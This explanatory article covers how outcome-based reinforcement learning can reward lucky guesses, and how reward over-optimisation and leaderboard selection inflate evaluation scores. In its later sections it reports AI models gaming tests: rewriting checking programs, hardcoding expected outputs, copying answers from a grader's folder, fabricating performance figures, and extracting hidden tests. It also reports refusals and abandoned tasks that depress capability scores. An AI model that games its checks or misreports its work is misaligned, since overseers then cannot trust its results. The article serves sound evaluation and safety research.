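An evaluation only records a lucky guess, but training can reward it and so teach the model to guess more often. Developers often train reasoning models with the same kind of pass/fail check that testers use, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an *outcome reward*.

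### From a mark to a training signal

The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness that the responses differ. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats with more questions.

The dominant algorithm, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others in its group. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the formula for a response's *advantage*:

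advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

A positive advantage makes the whole response likelier, including its reasoning, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model judges the flawed proof from the running example eight times. In two responses, it finds the division by zero and answers "no". In the other six, it guesses, and three of the guesses are right. Five of the eight responses earn a reward, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484.

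| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, "no" | 2 | 1 | +0.77 | +1.55 |
| Guess, "no" | 3 | 1 | +0.77 | +2.32 |
| Guess, "yes" | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | −3.87 |

The algorithm reinforces each lucky response as strongly as each sound one. But the failed guesses' negative advantages outweigh the lucky guesses' positive ones, so the advantages of all the guesses sum to −1.55, or about −0.26 per guess on average. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that some developers give failures −1 instead of 0. This leaves the advantages unchanged because the formula rescales the rewards.

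Training discourages guessing only when some of the responses are soundly reasoned. If all eight are guesses and four are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training neither encourages nor discourages guessing. It still makes "no" more likely for this proof, and if most proofs in the training set are flawed, the model may learn to prefer "no" in general. If all eight responses are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, no matter how many were lucky guesses.

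Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

In the example, a quarter of the responses use sound reasoning (p = 1/4). Sound reasoning always reaches the right answer (α = 1), and unsound reasoning reaches it half the time (β = 1/2). After rewards are normalized within the group, sound reasoning averages +0.77 and unsound reasoning −0.26. As long as sound reasoning is right more often than unsound reasoning, training favours it, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

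Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail. Suppose the longer proofs in a training set are nearly always flawed, so judging a proof by its length is right 95% of the time, while careful checking, with occasional slips, is right 90% of the time. Training would then favour judging by length. Even when the condition holds, a shortcut that usually works makes α − β small, so an outcome reward does little to discourage the educated guesses that succeed most often.

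### Why guessing beats abstaining

If a ninth response says "I don't know", it earns 0 like any other failure. Its advantage is −1.12, while the six guesses average −0.11, so training discourages abstaining ten times as strongly as guessing. If the group has no sound responses, only eight guesses, half of them right, and one abstention, the guesses average +0.11 and the abstention gets −0.89, so training encourages guessing.

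Developers can change this by scoring wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0. In the original group of nine, an abstention and an average guess would then both have an advantage of −0.24. A larger penalty for errors would favour abstaining.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary outcome rewards can cut a model's refusals by more than 80%. They trained four open models on competition mathematics and tested them on unanswerable questions, such as ones missing a necessary fact. Every prompt in their mathematics data included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know. After training, the models gave that response to at most 16% of the unanswerable questions in any of the three test sets, and usually to less than 2%.

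Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. On one test set, this raised the refusal rate of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 2% to 90%, although it barely helped the smallest model. The change also lowered Qwen's accuracy from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a harder contest. Part of the incentive to guess remained, because an honest "I don't know" still earned nothing on problems that have an answer.

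### When the reward is itself a prediction

No program can check whether a summary is good, so for tasks like summarisation, developers train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of responses and use its scores as the reward. The scores only approximate what people want, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the differences. *Over-optimisation* happens when the measured reward keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

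Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these. They then optimised a language model's responses for a proxy's score while tracking the gold score, which rose at first and then fell.

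They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by generating n responses and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. For the second method, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(u − vd)

where u and v are fitted constants and d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the model's original ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Quality peaks at d = u/2v and is back where it started at d = u/v. With reinforcement learning the formula was R = d(u − v log d), which also rises and then falls.

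Training the proxy on more data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. A penalty for moving too far from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold model wasn't a person, so the exact curves may not carry over to human preferences. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall when developers trained directly on preferences, without a reward model.

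A program that compares a number with the answer key is much harder to fool with fluent writing, which is one reason developers use it. If the answer key is right, a rising score means that the model gives more correct answers. But correct answers are also only a proxy for sound reasoning, and the score can rise without the reasoning improving.

### Rewards for individual steps

Developers can also reward correct steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. For each version of the model, people checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct answers.

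Some versions first learned to imitate human-written solutions, while others began with only five worked examples in the prompt. Each version produced 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one either by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
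| Human solutions, then outcome rewards | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Outcome rewards only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Outcome rewards only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from a model trained on answers | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from a model trained on steps | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

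The similarity between the last two rows is surprising because one of the reward models was trained without labels for individual steps. It was trained to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the outcomes it was trained on, presumably because a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset. The figures for faulty reasoning are also noisy. For example, the 3.4% becomes 0% if both human raters must agree on an error and 6.8% if one is enough.

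Step labels had a clearer advantage on harder mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label. A larger reward model judged each step for the first kind and the whole solution for the second. The third recorded only whether the final answer matched the key. Reward models trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data, and those trained on final-answer labels performed worst.

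The gap between the two kinds of whole-solution label matters especially for guessing, because the answer check counts solutions that reach the right answer by luck as correct. Lightman and colleagues name these false positives as the answer check's main weakness, but add that the MATH problems they used arguably exaggerate it. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that they reached 78.2% accuracy on MATH with step-level supervision.

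A reward model that judges steps can still be gamed like any other, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried rewarding the share of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was very confident about, and progress stalled after some early gains. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used a step-level reward model to filter the solutions a model learned from, and test accuracy rose and then fell as the filtering got heavier.

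Ding and colleagues settled on a simpler reward of 1 for a sound correct solution, 0 for a correct solution with a flaw, and −1 for a wrong answer. In the group of eight responses to the flawed proof, the sound responses would get an advantage of +1.44, the lucky guesses +0.16 and the failed guesses −1.12. The lucky guesses still have a slightly positive advantage because wrong answers outnumber sound ones. Once sound responses outnumber wrong answers, the advantage of a lucky guess turns negative. Ding and colleagues intend this shift because they regard flawed successes as stepping stones for a model that can't yet solve the problem properly.

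The method needs a judge to find the flaws, but a judge that only has to choose between "flawed" and "not flawed" can also guess. Ding and colleagues therefore trained theirs to give the position of the first error and reduced its reward in proportion to how far off its answer was. If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4 and the judge picks step 7, its reward is 0.7 instead of 1.

### Better reasoning or better aim?

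RLVR clearly raises scores on mathematics and programming tests, but researchers disagree about whether it improves reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it mostly makes models better at selecting solutions they could already produce. Their evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Trained models do better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original *base models* catch up and often overtake them. They conclude that the set of problems a model can solve often shrinks during training.

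Wen and colleagues reply that with so many attempts, the base model gets credit for luck. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. Of the eight responses to the flawed proof, five have the right answer and two are sound. If two responses are chosen at random, the chance that at least one has the right answer is 1 − 3/28 ≈ 89%, and the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 15/28 ≈ 46%.

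The objection is strong for the AIME, the contest behind the main results. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time, and a base model guesses far better than that.

With the new measure, Wen and colleagues found that the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, no longer caught up with a version trained by RLVR on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The trained version stayed well ahead even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on a benchmark that includes many physics problems.

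These results depend on the grader, an 8-billion-parameter model that checked each solution several times. The researchers confirmed some of its judgments by hand, and the gap on the AIME remained when they required a solution to pass every check. But a small grader may favour the thorough style that RLVR produces, or miss unsound steps in a polished solution, and repeating the checks would not correct either mistake.

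Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps. Later, the model got most of the easier training questions right on nearly every attempt, yet a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws. This is expected with GRPO, because a group in which every answer is right provides no training signal.

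The little evidence so far from inside models favours the sceptics. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied 13 snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They planted errors in its solutions and trained simple predictors to detect them from the model's activations. For the main type of error, the predictors' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, with no clear trend. They conclude that RLVR doesn't change the model's thinking.

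That claim goes beyond the evidence. The first snapshot came after 200 steps of training, so the study would have missed any earlier change. Wen and colleagues saw gains within 20 steps of their own, much larger run. Recognizing a planted error is also a different skill from avoiding one. Bangera and Gupta report that coverage with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, while Yue and colleagues describe shrinkage, but the rise amounts to three of Bangera and Gupta's 128 problems.

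Outside mathematics, the effect seems to depend on whether a task requires written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, such as rotating matrices and solving small sudokus. They cut off its reasoning at successive points to see how much the removed part affected its answer. They also had another model work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without the question, and checked whether its two answers matched.

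After training, the reasoning affected the answer less in 19 tasks, and in 17 it became less sufficient for the other model. On tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer immediately did about 5 percentage points better than one trained to reason first. On the others, the model trained to reason first did 18 points better. So the model seems to have stopped relying on written steps mainly where they didn't help. Neither measure tests directly whether the reasoning is sound, since a valid solution may refer to the question without repeating it.

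Yu and colleagues also reversed the decline. On eight tasks with very low scores, both measures rose substantially when the researchers showed the model 64 worked solutions from a stronger model before RLVR. Adding either measure to the reward also helped, without reducing accuracy.

Two studies of models that process images report a clearer trade-off. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), outcome rewards raised accuracy from 51% to 54%, but the reasoning became less reliable, and adding a step-level reward model hardly helped. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) found that a model trained to rate image quality wrote more useful reasoning but relied on it less, and could learn shortcuts unrelated to quality.

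### Do outcome rewards cause unsound reasoning?

Guo and colleagues say that their results "strongly suggest" that optimising only for final outcomes can encourage shortcuts. About half of the correct answers in MathOlympiadEval had unsound reasoning, which they describe as a symptom of reward hacking. But because they tested only models trained with outcome rewards, their study shows that unsound reasoning persists after such training but does not show that the training caused it.

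Models also reach correct answers through flawed solutions without RLVR. Ding and colleagues had an AI judge examine solutions with correct final answers from three models, including a base model, and it found flaws in 20% to 40% of them. A model can learn to extrapolate from a few cases from training on human text, before any training that rewards correct answers.

Uesato and colleagues report the kind of comparison that Guo and colleagues lack. Adding outcome rewards to a model that had learned from human solutions changed the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference well within the disagreement between raters. Without the human solutions, the share was 19.8%, but that model differed in what it learned from as well as in the reward. The study used grade-school problems and a 2022 model, so it is weak evidence about olympiad mathematics.

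The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that outcome rewards leave in place bad reasoning that a different reward would reduce. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with outcome rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. The number of correct answers with flawed reasoning therefore grew along with the number with sound reasoning. In an otherwise similar run that treated correct answers with flawed reasoning as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with a higher score on the 2024 AIME than the model trained with outcome rewards.

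## How far these worries apply to evaluations outside training

Lucky answers are a problem in training because the algorithm reinforces them. If nobody trains a model on its evaluation score, a lucky answer to one question doesn't make the model any likelier to guess or take a shortcut on the next. This is a good reason to think that, for blind guessing, worries about reward hacking mostly don't carry over to evaluations. But they can still apply because of the model's earlier training, the choice of which scores to publish, leaked questions, or what the model does during the test.

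### Measuring, selecting and training

Measuring a model doesn't change it. If it knows 60 of the 100 proofs and guesses on the other 40, it will get about 20 of those right by luck, and about the same number on another 100 proofs of the same kind. Testers can estimate this error and subtract it. Over-optimisation requires a process that keeps changing the responses to raise the score, which a plain measurement doesn't have.

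Selection means using scores to choose among models, prompts or settings. It doesn't change the candidates, but it affects which ones people use or read about.

The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows why selecting models by a test can be much safer than training them on it. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, one with the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a random model that passed has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and a slight change is enough to get a misaligned model through, nearly all of them will pass, and a random model that passed will have only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

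The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate "I want a million pounds". Stopping strangers to ask them will probably turn up a French speaker, but a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will attract people who looked it up.

Selection still can't make up for a weak test. If 1% of the models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The post also acknowledges that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get, rather than picking methods at random and stopping at the first pass.

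A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to treating training and validation as entirely separate, because training objectives already overlap with many of the things developers want to test. This is true of capability tests, since many models train on mathematics problems with checkable answers and are then tested on similar ones.

### Habits carried over from training

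A model that learned a shortcut under outcome rewards can use it on a test that played no part in its training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a number game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution and the program that checks it, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the check.

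Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the models to imitate about 15,600 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which involved cheating. They later tested three models on HumanEval, a programming benchmark they hadn't used in training, showing the models up to three test cases per problem and hiding the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that contained cheating, such as copying the expected outputs into the code, rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A small OpenAI model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

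In the number game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to rewrite the checking program, a different trick from copying expected outputs, so the models seem to have learned a general tendency to exploit tests. But outcome rewards alone often didn't produce this tendency. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the imitation data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated in the number game, even after reinforcement learning.

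Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two much larger models that share a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example responses, exploited a flaw in the test in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Those rates would match 1 and 25 tasks out of 180, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Thaman calls this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more reward hacking, but acknowledges that the models' training also differed in other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, more cautiously calls the comparison suggestive. Ren and colleagues found that newer versions usually took fewer shortcuts, so the rate doesn't necessarily rise as models improve.

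These experiments involve tests that a model can tamper with or write code to fool. Khalifa and colleagues argue that mathematics marked by final answer has no such loophole. That is true if the aim is a correct answer, but a model can still get the mark by guessing or by relying on a pattern it hasn't proved.

A habit of guessing instead of abstaining raises a model's score only if the test allows abstention, and correcting for chance can remove most of the gain. A habit of using surface cues is worse, because guesses based on a cue can be right more often than chance, and the correction counts the extra right answers as knowledge.

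Testers can find out whether a model relies on a cue by changing the cue without changing the right answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses this method on models that had learned to copy answers from hints in mathematics problems. Replacing the correct hint with a wrong one made a copying model fail. This is a stricter check than removing the hint. On the proof test, testers could add harmless lines to the valid proofs. If the model still scored about 80%, it probably wasn't judging proofs by their length. To show that reinforcement learning hadn't taught the model to use such cues, testers would also have to run the same check on the version from before that training.

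### Choosing the best of many scores

Suppose a developer has 20 models, each with an 80% chance of judging any given proof correctly. The developer tests them all on 100 proofs and publishes the best score. Each score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score should average about 87.5. The exact binomial calculation gives 87.2, because scores near the top have less room to rise.

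The table gives the expected best score for different numbers of models, assuming that their errors are independent.

| Models tested | Best of the blind guessers | Best of the 80% models | The 80% models' best score, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 60 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 84.6 | 69 |
| 20 | 59.3 | 87.2 | 74 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 79 |

None of the models improved, yet the highest-scoring of the 20 appears 7 points better than it is. Correcting for guessing doubles this error to 14 points, because the formula subtracts an average amount of luck and the top scorer probably had more than that. If the same model were tested on 100 new proofs, its expected score would again be 80. A longer test would also reduce the error. With 1,000 proofs, the highest of the 20 scores would exceed 80 by only about 2.3 points.

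Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that its organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models.

The researchers tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies was well within the published margins of error, so a company could move up several places by chance alone.

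This is clear evidence that selection can change a ranking, but it doesn't show how much Meta gained, because the scores of its private versions aren't public. The paper's simulations don't settle the size of the effect either, since one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

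Real candidates' scores are rarely independent. Versions of the same model tend to fail the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together when the questions change, and the highest scorer gains less from luck. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the winner's expected excess is roughly √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in five versions of a small Qwen model. It was 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole MMLU subjects. In the example with 20 models, the first value would reduce the excess from about 7 points to about 5, and the second would reduce it to about 2. The right correction therefore depends on what a new test would look like, as well as on how many models the developer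 tried.

Yang and Chen also examined 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than a neighbouring model from another provider. For 391 of them, the gap was too small to rule out chance even without any hidden selection. The top model's lead was one of the three exceptions. Under their simplest assumptions, that lead would still have been large enough to rule out chance if the model had been selected from 13 hidden versions, but not from 27 unless the versions' scores were highly correlated. They don't claim that anyone made such a selection on this leaderboard. Their results suggest that sampling error is usually the first reason to doubt a small lead, and that selection matters mostly for the few leads that sampling error is unlikely to explain.

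A developer can also test many prompts on one model and choose the one that scores best, which inflates the score. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this inflation the "winner's curse". They distinguish the chosen prompt's performance on the questions used to choose it from how well the whole prompt search procedure will do on new questions, which is usually what a user wants to know.

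They estimate it by fixing a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splitting a separate pool of questions. Each time, they use one part to weight the prompts and the other to score the result. In experiments on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

Retesting the winning model on new questions removes the luck that helped it win, but may not expose its shortcuts. If one of the 20 models judges proofs by length, and longer or shorter proofs in the test are more often correct, that shortcut may help it win and will also help it on new proofs from the same source. Selection can therefore favour a shortcut without any training on the score. Detecting this requires new proofs whose length doesn't predict whether they are correct.

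A developer can rule out selection on a test by choosing the model, prompt and settings before seeing any scores. If the developer has already used scores to choose, a fresh test of the chosen combination shows how much of its original score was luck. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers to report how many candidates they tried and provide a record showing that they fixed the list of candidates before getting any results. The number alone isn't enough, because a developer might have used early results to design later candidates.

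### Similar and leaked questions

A model can also train on the test without anyone intending it. Questions and answers posted online may end up in its training data, or a developer may train it on questions that closely resemble the test. The model can then recall an answer or recognise a familiar type of question. The correction for guessing doesn't help, because it treats a memorised answer as knowledge.

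Singh and colleagues measured how training on questions similar to a test's affects scores. They trained models on different mixtures of data while keeping the total amount of training constant. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little.

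Some of that gain may reflect real skill, since a model that learns what people on Chatbot Arena ask for may give them better answers. But results on the other tasks didn't support treating the higher score as a sign of general ability. The experiment also used similar data deliberately, and its test compared responses instead of checking them against an answer key. It shows how much such data can help, but not how often developers use it or how much it would raise scores on mathematics tests.

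Private testing can supply this kind of data. When the researchers tested three private versions on Chatbot Arena instead of one, the share of the site's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that tests many versions gets more prompts to train on and more chances to pick a lucky score.

The best check for leaked questions is a set of new ones that the model can't have seen, such as the unpublished research problems in First Proof. If a model does as well on new questions as on old ones of equal difficulty, leaks probably didn't help it much. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the new questions may be harder. Testers can check this by giving both sets to an older model that finished training before either set existed. If the older model scores about the same on both but the newer model does much worse on the new set, a leak is a likely explanation.

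### Working towards the scorer during the test

Some AI agents can search for faults in the grader even outside training. An agent with access to files and software tools can try something during the test, look at the result and try again.

METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that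 described the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depends mainly on how METR treats these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before* notes that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, so the two larger estimates rest on very little data.

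It is also doubtful to assume that the model could have done the tasks honestly, as counting the runs as successes does, or that it couldn't, as counting them as failures does. Discarding the runs isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

A case from Thaman shows that a model may cheat on a task it can do. OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. It found a folder meant for the grader that contained the answers, and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly. In other runs, models faked the work. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read a program that checked whether a report contained certain performance figures, then made up plausible figures and submitted an empty file as its trained model.

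Cheating differs from guessing because someone who copies from the answer key has excellent grounds for believing the answer and will be right almost every time. A chance rate, whether one half or one in a million, doesn't indicate how often cheating happens. Making answers hard to guess, requiring the model to pass every run, and penalizing wrong answers don't help against cheating, because the same loophole can produce the right answer each time.

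A model that only writes text can gamble on an answer. In one solution that Ren and colleagues collected, the model writes "I will bet on a small solution I missed" and then checks a possible answer. The model had no access to the grader and was guessing at a solution, so the methods for grading reasoning apply to it.

To find out whether cheating affected a score, testers can close the loophole and run the task again. Thaman did this across the benchmark and cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models' success at the tasks, which a hidden program checked separately, didn't fall. Most of the cheating in that benchmark was therefore easy to prevent, and the models hadn't needed it to succeed. If a score dropped sharply after such a change, that would show the models had relied on the loophole.

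A model that doesn't cheat on one set of tasks may still cheat on others. Thaman found that models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. METR believes that the prompts and exact wording of a task can also affect the rate, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns that METR's published rates are specific to the tasks and the software around the model. A tester therefore can't subtract DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 13.9% exploit rate from a score on another test. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around restrictions, which is a security problem as well as a scoring problem.

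### Ruling an ability in or out

How much an inflated score matters depends on the claim it supports. If a company says that its model can check proofs, lucky answers make the claim look stronger than it is. But if a safety team wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a low score that includes some lucky answers is cautious evidence, because the model's real ability is probably even lower. A score that understates the model's ability is the more dangerous error in this case.

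Suppose a laboratory decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it scores 60% or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. One model would get 80% right if it tried every question, but it refuses 30% of them at random. Its score is 0.7 × 80% = 56%, so the laboratory wrongly clears it. A weaker model with a true score of 55% might score 62% by luck and receive safeguards it doesn't need. Unneeded safeguards waste time and money, but a user who gets around the first model's refusals gains access to dangerous knowledge that the laboratory believed the model lacked.

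Correcting for guessing can make this worse because it also lowers the score of a model that knows the material but makes careless mistakes. A laboratory that applies the correction must lower its threshold to match.

The AI Security Institute's cybersecurity transcripts show outright refusals and some less obvious failures. Three models eventually stopped working on some tasks and wrote long messages about why they couldn't continue. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high". All of these failures can lower a pass rate below what a determined user could achieve.

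*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show what it can do. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that companies often do it badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but the original score couldn't have ruled that out. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts.

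The change in DeepMind's score shows how a test's purpose affects its design. A model that gets several attempts at a yes/no question can easily pass by guessing, so a pass is poor evidence that it can reason. But a person trying to misuse a model can ask many times and keep the best result. A test meant to rule out danger should therefore also allow several attempts if success is easy to recognise and hard to reach by luck.

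Even a well-elicited score needs a threshold. Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI's 2025 reports did not say what score on professional-level hacking challenges would have indicated danger. The reports cited the models' limited success as evidence of safety, although one system solved 70% of the challenges. One commenter defends high thresholds, arguing that current tests leave out long-term memory and learning on the job, so a model may do well on them and still be of limited practical use. That could justify a high threshold, but a company would still have to state the threshold and explain it.

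How to interpret METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the claim being tested. Anyone claiming that the model can do long software tasks should count cheating as failure, because those runs don't show it doing the work. But the resulting figure of 11.3 hours can't safely be used to rule out that ability, because the model may have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. In an evaluation of hacking, finding a way to extract hidden tests would itself count as evidence of ability.

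METR concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, the highest level in the company's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on any of its three estimates.
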